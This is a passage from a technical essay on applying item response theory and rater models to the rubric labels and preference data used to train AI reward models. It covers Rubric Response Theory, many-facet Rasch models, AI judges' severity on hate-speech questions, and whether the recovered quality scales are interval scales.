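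A criterion's floor, its rate of default approval, can therefore be separated from quality in principle, if criteria discriminate differently and follow the assumed curve, but estimating it is much harder. Noventa and colleagues review a long record of unstable estimates, which arise because very different combinations of difficulty, discrimination and floor can produce almost the same curve over the examinees' range of ability. Easy items are especially difficult because few examinees are weak enough to reveal the floor. A lenient criterion would have the same problem if developers collected labels only on fairly good responses. Maris and Bechger expect similar trouble when discriminations are nearly equal.

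### How precise a finite set of labels can be

Suppose we know a criterion's difficulty and have a single yes label. Every increase in quality makes that yes more probable, so the best-fitting quality is infinite. With a single no, it is minus infinity. The same happens with ten labels if they all agree.

Many methods avoid infinite estimates by adding a *prior*, an assumption about how quality is distributed before anyone sees the labels. For example, with a logistic curve, a difficulty of 0, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable quality after a single yes is 0.40. If the prior's standard deviation is 2 instead, the most probable quality is 1.04. The size of the estimate therefore comes largely from the prior.

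Mixed labels contain information about distance. Consider *n* Rasch criteria whose difficulty matches the quality of the response, so that each gets a yes half the time. A small rise in quality of *δ* raises the expected number of yeses by *nδ*/4. The number of yeses also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Dividing this standard deviation by *n*/4 gives the standard error of the estimated quality, 2/√*n*. This is 0.63 logits for ten matched criteria and 0.2 for a hundred.

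Statisticians compute this precision from the *Fisher information*, which measures how much we can expect to learn from a label about small differences in quality. For the logistic curve, each criterion contributes *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a yes. Contributions from independent labels add up, and the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table shows the result for Rasch criteria.

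| Chance of a yes on each criterion | 10 criteria | 30 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

Criteria that nearly every response satisfies provide little information. If each has a 95% chance of a yes, a hundred criteria give a standard error of 0.46, which is worse than the 0.37 from 30 well-matched ones. With only ten such criteria, all ten labels will be yes 60% of the time, and the response's score then has no finite estimate without a prior.

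A standard error of 0.63 is large for a reward. If a response has an estimated quality of 0, a rough 95% interval runs from −1.24 to 1.24, so its true chance of a yes on a criterion of difficulty 0 could be from 22% to 78%. Suppose ten criteria have the same difficulty, and the true quality of one response is half a logit above that difficulty while the true quality of another is half a logit below. The worse response will satisfy at least as many criteria as the better one 18% of the time. With a hundred such criteria, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

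These figures assume that we know the difficulties and discriminations. Estimating them from the same labels adds error, and using a new rubric for each prompt leaves few responses to estimate them from.

### When the count is enough

Many teams would score a response simply by counting its yeses. Rasch's model gives a justification for this. To get the probability of a whole set of labels, we multiply the probabilities of the separate labels. For a response with *k* yeses, the product is

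e^(*kθ*) × e^−(sum of *b* over the satisfied criteria) / (product of 1 + e^(*θ* − *b*) over all criteria).

The denominator is the same whichever criteria the response satisfies. The second factor depends on which ones, but it doesn't contain *θ*, so only the count *k* affects which quality fits best. Statisticians call the count *sufficient* because, once we know it, the full list of labels adds no information about *θ*.

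Under Rasch's model, a response that satisfies only a hard criterion gets the same reward as one that satisfies only an easy criterion. Satisfying the hard criterion is strong evidence of quality, but failing the easy one is equally strong evidence against it, and the two cancel exactly.

In the logistic two-parameter model, the first factor becomes e^(*θ* × sum of *a* over the satisfied criteria). The best estimate then depends on a count of yeses, each weighted by its criterion's discrimination. Birnbaum gives an extreme example with two items of discrimination 100 and two of discrimination 1. The possible scores are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202, so the two weak items only break ties between examinees who did equally well on the strong ones. Difficulty still doesn't affect the ranking, although it can change the distances between rewards.

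The normal curve lacks this property. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, among response curves with a 50% chance of a yes at the criterion's difficulty, only the logistic curve makes the weight of a label independent of difficulty. Under the normal curve, a yes raises the estimate more on a hard criterion than on an easy one, and a no lowers it less. They also prove that changing one difficulty can reverse the ranking of two responses even if their labels stay the same.

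The table shows the case from the proof, which has three criteria with discrimination 1. The second and third criteria have difficulty 0, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Difficulty of the first criterion | Reward for satisfying only the second and third | Reward for satisfying only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

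If the first criterion is hard enough, a response that meets only that criterion ranks above one that meets two others. But a response that meets every criterion another response meets, and at least one more, ranks higher regardless of how difficult each criterion is.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how reliable the labels are. The logistic curve limits how much one label can influence the estimate, but under the normal curve that influence grows without limit as the label becomes more surprising, so one mistaken yes on a very hard criterion can raise a reward a great deal. Yet Birnbaum notes that if the normal curve is stretched by a factor of 1.7, its probabilities differ from those of the logistic curve by less than one percentage point everywhere. It would therefore take a great many labels to show which curve's rule for combining them is right.

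### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve for Rubric Response Theory, their method for turning labels into rewards. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt. Developers usually assign points to each criterion and use the share of points earned as the reward. Rubric Response Theory instead trains a network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so it can be used on rubrics outside its training data.

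At each training step, the language model writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and GPT-5.5 labels every response on every criterion. The reward for each response is its most probable quality, given its labels, the predicted difficulties and discriminations, and a normal prior centred on 0. Finally, the method adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to that step's labels.

The fixed prior leads to the comparison problem that van der Linden and Barrett describe. For two criteria that the researchers chose afterwards, the share of yeses rose during training while the predicted difficulty fell. Part of the model's improvement appeared as lower difficulty rather than better responses, so a reward of 1 late in training may not mean the same as a reward of 1 early on.

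The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and measured the percentage of criteria that its responses satisfied, averaged over four datasets. The points-based reward scored 73.4%, and Rubric Response Theory scored 1.7 points higher. This is weak evidence for the method, since each condition had one training run and the confidence intervals cover only differences between prompts. With two other base models, the method scored 0.2 points below the points-based reward and 0.1 points above it. The labels also came from an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting responses.

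The item response formula alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. With every discrimination set to 1 and difficulties taken from the observed share of yeses, scores stayed within about 0.2 points of the points-based reward. Predicting difficulty and discrimination from text added at least a point, and updating the network during training added another half point. POW3R, which keeps a weighted sum of points but adjusts the weights during training, achieved about half the gain.

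To see more clearly what the model recovers, the researchers hid one label at a time and predicted it from the response's other labels. They measured how often a randomly chosen yes received a higher predicted probability of yes than a randomly chosen no. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Across all criteria | Within one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other labels | 69.3% | 65.8% |
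| Item response model, equal discriminations | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Item response model, varying discriminations | 79.5% | 65.8% |

Across all criteria, the item response models did much better than a plain average of the yes/no labels because they accounted for how hard each criterion was. But all three methods did equally well at telling which responses would satisfy the same criterion. This second task is closer to what a reward is for.

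Letting discrimination vary raised accuracy across all criteria by only 0.1 points. The exam items in Birnbaum's data clearly differed in discrimination, so the small gain may be specific to rubrics, or to the training objective, whose penalty can pull discriminations towards 1. Varying discriminations did make the order of responses more stable when the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels. But if rubric criteria discriminate almost equally, a model with floors for default approval would come close to the case that Maris and Bechger showed to be unidentified.

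When the AI judge labelled the same response and criterion three times, only 1.27% of the labels on average disagreed with the majority. Because the judge was nearly consistent, most of the noise in the model must reflect criteria that favour different responses. Repeating the same judgments would therefore add almost nothing, and greater precision requires more criteria.

Those criteria must also differ from one another. The estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording. If ten matched criteria were really five criteria stated twice, with identical labels within each pair, the standard error would be 0.89 instead of 0.63.

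More practically, the method needs fewer labels. In 52% to 81% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, all the responses in a group received the same label on a criterion, so those labels did little to separate them. Computerised exams save time by choosing each question based on the examinee's earlier answers, and Yazdani and colleagues do the same with criteria. After each round of labels, they choose the criterion with the most Fisher information at the current quality estimates.

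Using half the criteria cut requests to the judge by 49% on the two datasets measured and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%. The trained model scored within 0.1 points of the one trained on points with every criterion labeled. Using fewer criteria did lower accuracy, since the same method scored 74.6% with all the criteria and a fixed network. Choosing half the criteria at random gave 73.0%, so careful selection added about half a point at most.

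## Can differences between raters be separated from differences in quality?

In the experiments with Rubric Response Theory, one AI judge labelled every response. When thousands of people share the labelling, a "no" may mean that the response is poor or that the rater is strict. Statistical models can separate these two explanations only if developers collect the labels in a suitable way.

### Severity and discrimination

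A rater's *severity* is how high their threshold lies. In the late 1980s the psychometrician John Linacre added severity to Rasch's model to create the *many-facet Rasch model*, in which each influence on a label is a "facet". For yes/no labels, the model is

log-odds of a yes = *θ* − *δ* − *α*,

where *θ* is the quality of the response, *δ* the difficulty of the criterion and *α* the severity of the rater. Suppose a response has quality 1 and the criterion has difficulty 0. A lenient rater with severity −1 says yes 88% of the time, and a strict one with severity 1 says yes 50% of the time.

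Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used the full version to measure hate speech. It also handles answers with several ordered levels, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree":

log(P(level *k*)/P(level *k* − 1)) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ.

The extra term *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of moving up from level *k* − 1 to level *k*. A yes/no question has only one such step, so we can include *τ* in *δ*. All four terms are in log-odds, so we can place responses, criteria and raters on one scale.

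Raters, like criteria, can also differ in *discrimination*, or how steeply their probability of a yes rises with quality. The log-odds of a yes then become *a*(*θ* − *δ* − *α*), where *a* is the rater's discrimination. A rater with discrimination 0 says yes half the time, regardless of quality.

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters have the same discrimination. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains, "generalized" versions drop this assumption. This makes severity harder to interpret, because which rater looks stricter can depend on the quality of the response. Suppose one rater has threshold 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has threshold 0.5 and discrimination 2. For a response of quality −1, the first says yes 38% of the time and the second 5%. For a response of quality 2, the first says yes 73% of the time and the second 95%.

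Kennedy and colleagues avoided models with varying discriminations for a similar reason. They wanted the criteria to keep the same order of difficulty for every comment. They removed inconsistent raters from the data.

### Raters must overlap

Suppose Ana approves of 80% of the responses she sees and Ben approves of 50% of a different set. The log-odds differ by 1.39. Ben may be stricter by 1.39, the responses he saw may be worse by 1.39, or the difference may come partly from each. In the formula, we can add any constant to both Ben's severity and the quality of every response he judged without changing any label probability. Having Ana and Ben use the same criteria doesn't help, because the constant cancels for each criterion separately.

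If two raters label some of the same responses, the model can separate differences in their severity from differences in quality. A shared response has one quality, so any difference in the raters' log-odds of saying yes to it must come from severity. The overlap can also be indirect: if Ana shares responses with Chloe, and Chloe shares others with Ben, the model can compare Ana's severity with Ben's. But if the raters fall into two sets with no shared responses, the model can't determine the constant offset between the two sets' scales, however many labels each set produces.

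When discrimination also varies between raters, the scale's unit can differ between the two sets as well. The overlap must then include responses of different quality, because a single shared response gives only one point on each rater's curve.

Developers can also link raters by making assumptions about the quality of the responses each one judges. If they randomly assign many responses to each rater, they can assume that every rater's set is equally good on average and treat differences in approval rates as differences in severity. Alternatively, they can use anchors, which are responses whose quality they have fixed in advance.

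The hearts that Meta collected from chatbot users have neither kind of link. Each user sees their own conversation and chooses what to talk about, so someone who gives many hearts may be generous or may have received better messages.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has a linked design. Its final version, described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The comments take the place of an AI model's responses, and the latent quantity is how hateful each comment is. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide.

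Each rater received 26 comments. Twenty were new, and each new comment went to four raters. The other six came from a reference set that Kennedy and colleagues had chosen to cover the range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Because this set was small, each reference comment got between 500 and 1,200 ratings. They checked that this design produced one connected network, in which at most six links separated any two raters or comments.

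The reference comments took up almost a quarter of the raters' work, but without a correction for severity, a comment's score would depend noticeably on which four raters saw it. If the severities of individual raters have a standard deviation of 1, the average severity of four random raters has a standard deviation of 0.5. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for both comment scores and rater severities, so under the model, 94% of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences and 6% from estimation error.

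The questions followed a sensible order of difficulty, from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. Their estimated discriminations ranged only from 0.87 to 1.12, so treating the questions as equally discriminating was reasonable here. The researchers had sorted the reference comments into eight levels, but raters' judgments separated fewer levels than expected. On average, hostile comments scored about the same as dehumanising ones, and threats of violence scored about the same as calls for genocide.

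In the many-facet model, a strict rater and a lenient one should disagree, whereas most labeling projects treat disagreement between raters as a sign of poor data. Kennedy and colleagues point out that label quality depends instead on whether each rater is consistent.

### When strictness depends on the criterion

Using one severity number per rater means treating a strict rater as equally strict about everything. *Measurement invariance* is the broader requirement that a question works the same way for every rater or group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, distinguish two ways it can fail. A question may be harder for one group at every level of the latent quantity, which resembles a difference in severity, or its probability curve may be steeper for one group, which resembles a difference in discrimination.

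These failures can make it impossible to compare groups. Suppose the same bilingual raters judge an AI model's English and Japanese responses on three criteria, with these results:

| Criterion | Log-odds of a yes, English | Log-odds of a yes, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Polite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Japanese responses may be worse by 1, and the politeness criterion easier to satisfy in Japanese by the same amount. Or responses in the two languages may be equally good, and raters may apply the other two criteria more strictly to Japanese. Both explanations give exactly these log-odds. If we know that the accuracy criterion works the same way in both languages, we can use it as an anchor and conclude that the first explanation is right, whereas using politeness as the anchor, if we know that it works the same way, would support the second.

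International exams have the same problem. Translation or the local curriculum can make a question unusually hard in one country. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, analysed 169 right/wrong questions from the 2022 PISA survey, answered by 277,138 students in 37 countries. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, we can change the countries' average abilities and adjust the country-specific difficulties to compensate, without changing the distribution of answers. Wallin and Huang show that the unit of a group's scale is also undetermined if discriminations can differ between groups.

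Nobody knows in advance which exam questions work alike everywhere, so both papers assume that most country- or group-specific differences are zero. In the example above, this assumption favours the first explanation, because that explanation needs one exceptional criterion instead of two. But the labels don't support the first explanation over the second. Wallin and Huang warn that when many questions work differently across groups, the distinction between group differences and question differences becomes weak.

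PISA's procedure flags a question for a country when its answers deviate too far from a common model. Ouyang and colleagues note that PISA lowered the cut-off from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without clearly explaining why.

### AI raters on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested whether the hate speech questions work the same way for AI raters as for people. They asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer the questions for up to 5,990 comments from the corpus. They grouped the AI answers into the same categories as the human answers so that the two could be compared. Five of the ten questions (on inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and hate speech as such) had only two categories.

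A scale built from the AI answers alone put the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Part of the remaining disagreement may be error in the human scores, since many comments had only a few human raters.

The AI and human scales agreed less well on the spacing of the questions. Respect, attack and insult were about as far apart on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale. The questions at this severe end seem to work differently for AI raters. Greater consistency among AI raters would also widen the gaps, because a Rasch model measures distances relative to noise, but it should widen them across the whole scale.

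Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings and estimated a severity for each AI rater. In this study, a yes means that a comment is hateful, so a rater with *low* severity labels more comments as hateful. All nine AI raters had lower severity than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity (correlation 0.52).

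Giving each rater a single severity, however, hides differences between questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, all nine models were especially ready to say yes to the general question about hate speech, but generally less ready than expected to say yes to questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. About 88% of both people and AI raters called one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of AI raters called it genocidal. They suggest that the models read the most severe questions more literally.

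The models' strictness also depended on the order of the questions and the group a comment targeted, neither of which should matter. Reversing the question order made most models stricter, and the effect was significant for the four least capable ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it almost halved the odds of moving up to an answer indicating more hatefulness. Compared with the human scale, all nine models had a lower threshold for finding hatefulness in comments about Muslims, while most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people.

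Agreement between AI raters wouldn't reveal these problems. The models agreed well with each other on the original five-level question about violence, but they didn't use its levels in a consistent order, so "strongly agree" didn't reliably indicate a more violent comment than "agree".

The human anchors make human and AI raters comparable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits many-facet Rasch models separately to human and AI ratings of summaries. Each fit has its own zero point, so a severity of 0.5 in one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 in the other unless something links the two scales.

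### Choices remove severity but not discrimination

Asking a rater to choose between two responses avoids much of this difficulty. If the rater prefers whichever response stands higher above their threshold, and the difference is subject to logistic noise, the log-odds of choosing the first are

*a*((*θ*₁ − *α*) − (*θ*₂ − *α*)) = *a*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

The severity *α* cancels in comparisons, so a strict rater and a lenient one with the same discrimination make the same choices. This is an advantage over yes/no labels, but it also means we can't estimate a rater's severity from comparisons.

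The advantage disappears if developers build the pairs from yes/no labels given by different raters. Suppose response A has quality 1 and goes to a rater with severity 1.5, while response B has quality 0 and goes to a rater with severity −1.5. A gets a yes 38% of the time and B 82% of the time, so B usually wins in pairs with one yes and one no. If either rater compared the two responses directly, with discrimination 1, A would win 73% of the time.

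A rater's severity also does not cancel out of a comparison when it depends on the response. If a rater is stricter about long responses than short ones, that difference affects their choice between a long and a short response. The AI raters' varying thresholds for comments about different groups would affect comparisons in the same way.

A rater's discrimination stays in the formula and multiplies the difference in quality. This only changes the unit if all raters have the same discrimination, but it changes the relative distances when raters differ and developers pool their choices.

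Suppose half the raters have discrimination 2 and the other half choose at random. The pooled win rate for a given gap in quality is then the average of the first group's win rate and 50%.

| True gap | Win rate, careful raters | Win rate, all raters | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 75.0% | 1.10 |

The largest gap is four times the smallest, but its pooled log-odds are only 1.4 times as large. The better response can't win more than 75% of comparisons, because the random raters choose the worse one half the time. The pooled log-odds therefore can't exceed 1.10, and a gap of 4 produces almost the same value as a gap of 40. Adding more raters of the same two kinds would estimate these figures more precisely but wouldn't remove the compression.

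This happens because pooling averages the probabilities before taking the log-odds, and the log-odds of an average probability aren't the average of the log-odds. If we took the log-odds for each group first and then averaged them, we would get 1, 2 and 4, in exact proportion to the true gaps.

No Bradley-Terry reward can fit the pooled choices exactly. If A is 2 better than B and B is 2 better than C, the pooled log-odds are 1.05 for each of these pairs. Bradley-Terry adds these log-odds and predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true pooled figure is 75%. The fitted distances will therefore depend on which pairs the dataset contains. The order is still correct in this example because every careful rater ranks the responses the same way. Raters who want different things can cause worse problems, such as cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

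Knowing who gave each label helps separate differences between raters from differences in quality. Pooled win rates are the same whether half the raters are careful and half always guess, or every rater is careful half the time and guesses the other half, so we can't distinguish the two cases without rater identities. If each rater judges two pairs, each with a gap of 4, about 62% will get both right in the first case and about 56% in the second. With enough labels per rater, we can estimate each person's discrimination and give careless raters less weight, but public preference datasets often omit rater identities.

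### Repeating a judgment

A rater's consistency is easier to see when they judge the same response more than once. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, study this for AI judges that give yes/no verdicts on rubric criteria. They split the variance of a verdict into two parts:

variance of a verdict = variance of *q* between responses + average of *q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the probability that the judge passes a particular response. The first part reflects stable differences between responses and the second reflects the judge's inconsistency.

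A single verdict per response can't separate differences between responses from randomness in the judging. Suppose half of all responses pass a criterion. The judge may always pass the same half and fail the rest, or it may pass each response with probability one half every time. Single verdicts look the same in both cases. Two verdicts on the same response would always agree in the first case, but only half the time in the second.

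Averaging more verdicts reduces the noise. If two verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.3, stable differences between responses account for 30% of the variance of a single verdict and 68% of the variance of an average of five.

Yin and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge each of 16 responses to a prompt five times on every criterion. Their method then dropped criteria whose apparent differences between responses were probably noise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, they classed more than 40% of the criteria's signals during training as unstable. GPT-5.5 was much more consistent as the judge for Rubric Response Theory, so how much verdicts vary probably depends a good deal on the judge and the rubrics.

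Dropping unstable criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 30.6% to 33.7% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 43.9% to 47.5%. These figures are means over three training runs. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain didn't come just from collecting more labels.

Repeated verdicts show only whether a judge agrees with itself. When Yin and colleagues made the judge more consistent by having it always pick its most probable output instead of sampling at random, its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15% compared with its high-effort setting. A judge that always passes long answers would be perfectly consistent but have no discrimination for quality. To estimate discrimination as the rater model defines it, we need to compare a judge with other raters or with responses of known quality.

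### Calibrating each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much per-rater corrections improve predictions from an ordinary reward model. The main experiment uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored AI responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a straight line:

rating = slope × reward + offset + error.

The offset is how high a person's ratings are in general, so it works like severity with the sign reversed. The slope is how far their ratings move when the reward rises by 1. The slope is related to discrimination but differs from it, because someone can use the whole 0–100 range and still be inconsistent.

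A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable. PEBS therefore averages each person's line with the line for the whole population, giving the person's line more weight when it is fitted to more ratings. The table shows the typical error in predicting ratings that weren't used for fitting.

| Method | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
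| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Weighted average (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS lowered the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. Most of this gain came from learning that some people give higher ratings than others, which doesn't help identify better responses. Correcting only the offsets lowered the error by 7.46%, and the offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Correcting the slopes added about one percentage point, and only this part of the gain required meaningful rewards.

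The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without PEBS. Raj proves that this percentage cannot change when all slopes are positive, because a rising straight line never changes which of two responses scores higher. One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the result.

PEBS did improve the model's predicted probabilities for people's choices, lowering the Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%. Under this formula, the improvement must come from the slopes, because when the same person rates both responses, their offset cancels out of the difference, just as severity does. Raj instead attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets.

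The gain fell to 5.88% in a harder test, where Raj held out whole conversations. Offsets alone gave 4.70 percentage points of that gain. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than using one line for everyone, but it became useful with five or more. PEBS made predictions worse for about 28% of people.

These results may not carry over to binary labels. A rating of 85 shows that someone is generous or liked the response a lot, while a yes shows only that the response passed their threshold. Even if we knew the quality of every response exactly, five yes/no labels near a rater's threshold would let us estimate their severity only with a standard error of about 0.9 logits under Rasch's model. That is about the difference between a rater who approves of 50% of responses and one who approves of 71%. On MultiPref, where people chose between responses on a five-point scale, PEBS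 lowered the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted about 18%.

### Raters who change

All these corrections become harder if a rater's severity or discrimination changes as they work. Most rater models don't account for the order in which someone judges responses, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* allows severity and discrimination to change as the rater judges more responses.

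Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it has happened in RLHF. They show how such a change would affect the reward. If it affected 20% of labels and raised the preference for validating responses by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall preference for these responses would rise from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model.

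More labels wouldn't remove that advantage, because the change always shifts the labels in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make raters less independent. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to only 48 independent raters.

The effect of a change in raters depends on what changes. If tired raters become stricter about everything, they say yes less often, but their choices between responses stay the same. If they become careless, pooled choices compress the large gaps, as in the example with random raters. Only a change in what they like, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, consistently favours one type of response.

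Having several raters judge the same responses doesn't reveal a change in standards that affects all raters at once. Developers could detect such a change by mixing the same reference responses in with the others at regular intervals. A fall in the share of yes judgments on the reference responses would show that raters had become stricter, since the responses hadn't changed.

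## Are the recovered distances real, or produced by the assumed curve?

Even if every rater were equally strict and every criterion worked the same way for everyone, the distances between responses would still depend on both the labels and the curve a model assumes, as they do for summaries A, B and C.

### Stretching the scale and the curves together

Let *P*ⱼ(*θ*) be the chance that a response of quality *θ* gets a yes on criterion *j*. We can pick any strictly increasing function *g* and call *λ* = *g*(*θ*) the new quality. If we also replace each response curve by *P*ⱼ*(*λ*) = *P*ⱼ(*g*⁻¹(*λ*)), then

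*P*ⱼ*(*λ*) = *P*ⱼ(*g*⁻¹(*g*(*θ*))) = *P*ⱼ(*θ*).

Every response keeps its chance of a yes on every criterion, so even unlimited labels couldn't distinguish the two scales. When *g* is a straight line, it only shifts and stretches the whole scale. Shifting and stretching look like the only free choices in most models because a straight line turns a logistic curve into another logistic curve, while other functions change its shape.

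For example, we can exponentiate the Rasch model's quality *θ* and difficulty *b* by setting *λ* = e^*θ* and *β* = e^*b*. The chance of a yes becomes *λ*/(*λ* + *β*). Responses of quality 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so two equal gaps become gaps of 1.72 and 4.67. On a criterion of difficulty *b* = 0, both scales give yes rates of 50%, 73% and 88%.

The order of the responses stays the same when the assumed curve changes. That order is meaningful because, as Chen and colleagues point out, when every curve rises, a higher estimate predicts better results on every item.

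The psychometrician Frederic Lord had a practical reason to change the scale. In six sets of test data, Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations. He removed this correlation by stretching the upper part of the ability scale, which makes the curves there less steep. His new scale was proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694*θ* + 0.2252*θ*² + 0.0286*θ*³.

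This function always rises, so it keeps everyone in the same order. But the step from 1 to 2 on the old scale becomes 2.9 times as long on the new one as the step from −2 to −1. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009), an economist's review of the dispute, reports that Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale to the new one. Ballou found that some psychometricians regard such scales as interval scales, others accept only the order, and some call the choice arbitrary.

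### Choosing the distribution instead of the curve

*Nonparametric* item response models require only that each curve rises with quality, not that it is logistic or normal, so another assumption has to fix the scale. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) fixes the distribution of quality in the population.

If *f*(*θ*) is the density of quality on the old scale and *λ* = *g*(*θ*) is the new scale, the density on the new scale is *f*(*g*⁻¹(*λ*)) multiplied by the slope of *g*⁻¹ at *λ*. A suitable *g* can therefore turn any continuous distribution into any other. For example, *g* can spread quality evenly between 0 and 1, which makes it a percentile rank, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of the responses in the population.

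With this convention, labels on many criteria determine the curves. A theorem by He shows that if two sets of curves give the same probabilities for every pattern of labels, the largest difference between the sets shrinks to zero as the number of criteria grows. The theorem assumes a single latent quality and local independence, and it limits how flat or steep the curves can be. Douglas proved an earlier version in 2001, but it excluded the commonly used normal and logistic models. The extension by He covers them, including models with floors.

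This is because, with very many criteria, the share of yeses ranks the responses almost perfectly, and under He's convention a response's rank is its quality. We can then trace each criterion's curve from how often responses at each rank get a yes on it. Ten criteria rank responses much less precisely, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The distances still come from the convention. The table compares three responses at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles under different assumed distributions.

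| Assumed distribution of quality | Gap from 50th to 84th | Gap from 84th to 98th | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-normal (the normal scale exponentiated) | 1.72 | 4.67 | 2.7 |

Each distribution fits the labels equally well once we choose the matching curves, so we have to assume either the distribution or the curves to learn the other from the labels.

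### What the pattern across criteria can show

Choosing a logistic curve for one criterion just defines the scale. The claim that all the other criteria follow logistic curves of the same steepness on that scale is factual and could be false. Followers of Rasch defend interval measurement on this basis.

*Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* treats the zero point and the scaling factor as matters of convenience. In one of its suggested units, a response 10 units above a criterion's difficulty gets a yes 75% of the time, and a response 20 units above gets a yes 90% of the time. Changing the zero point and the scaling factor are the only changes that keep the logistic form, because that form requires distances to be proportional to differences in log-odds.

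Ballou describes a more general argument that doesn't need the logistic curve. It comes from the theory of *conjoint measurement*, which measures two things at once by trading one against the other. Here are the yes rates of three responses on two criteria:

| Criterion | Weak response | Middling response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Strict | 27% | 50% | 73% |

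The middling response gets the same yes rate on the strict criterion as the weak one gets on the lenient criterion. The strong response gets the same yes rate on the strict criterion as the middling one gets on the lenient criterion. Switching from the lenient to the strict criterion therefore cancels both the step from weak to middling and the step from middling to strong, and in this sense the two steps are equal. To conclude this, we only had to check which yes rates were the same.

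The labels could contradict a scale on which quality and difficulty add up. Suppose that switching between another pair of criteria exactly cancelled the step from weak to middling but more than cancelled the step from middling to strong. The upper step would then be shorter than the lower one by this measure, and no additive scale of quality and difficulty could fit both results. But if all such comparisons agree and some technical conditions hold, the additive scale is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

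Some followers of Rasch conclude that only his model can produce an interval scale, because when criteria differ in discrimination, their response curves cross, and which of two criteria is harder then depends on the quality of the response being judged. Ballou thinks this conclusion is too strong. A related theorem allows a third factor that multiplies the gap between quality and difficulty, as discrimination does, and still fixes the scale except for its zero point and unit.

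He also rejects the argument that a scale must be ordinal because a transformed version fits equally well. If we exponentiate the scale, the two steps that the same switch cancels become 1.72 and 4.67 long. The new scale still predicts every label, but its differences no longer represent the trade-off between quality and difficulty.

### Equal differences or equal ratios

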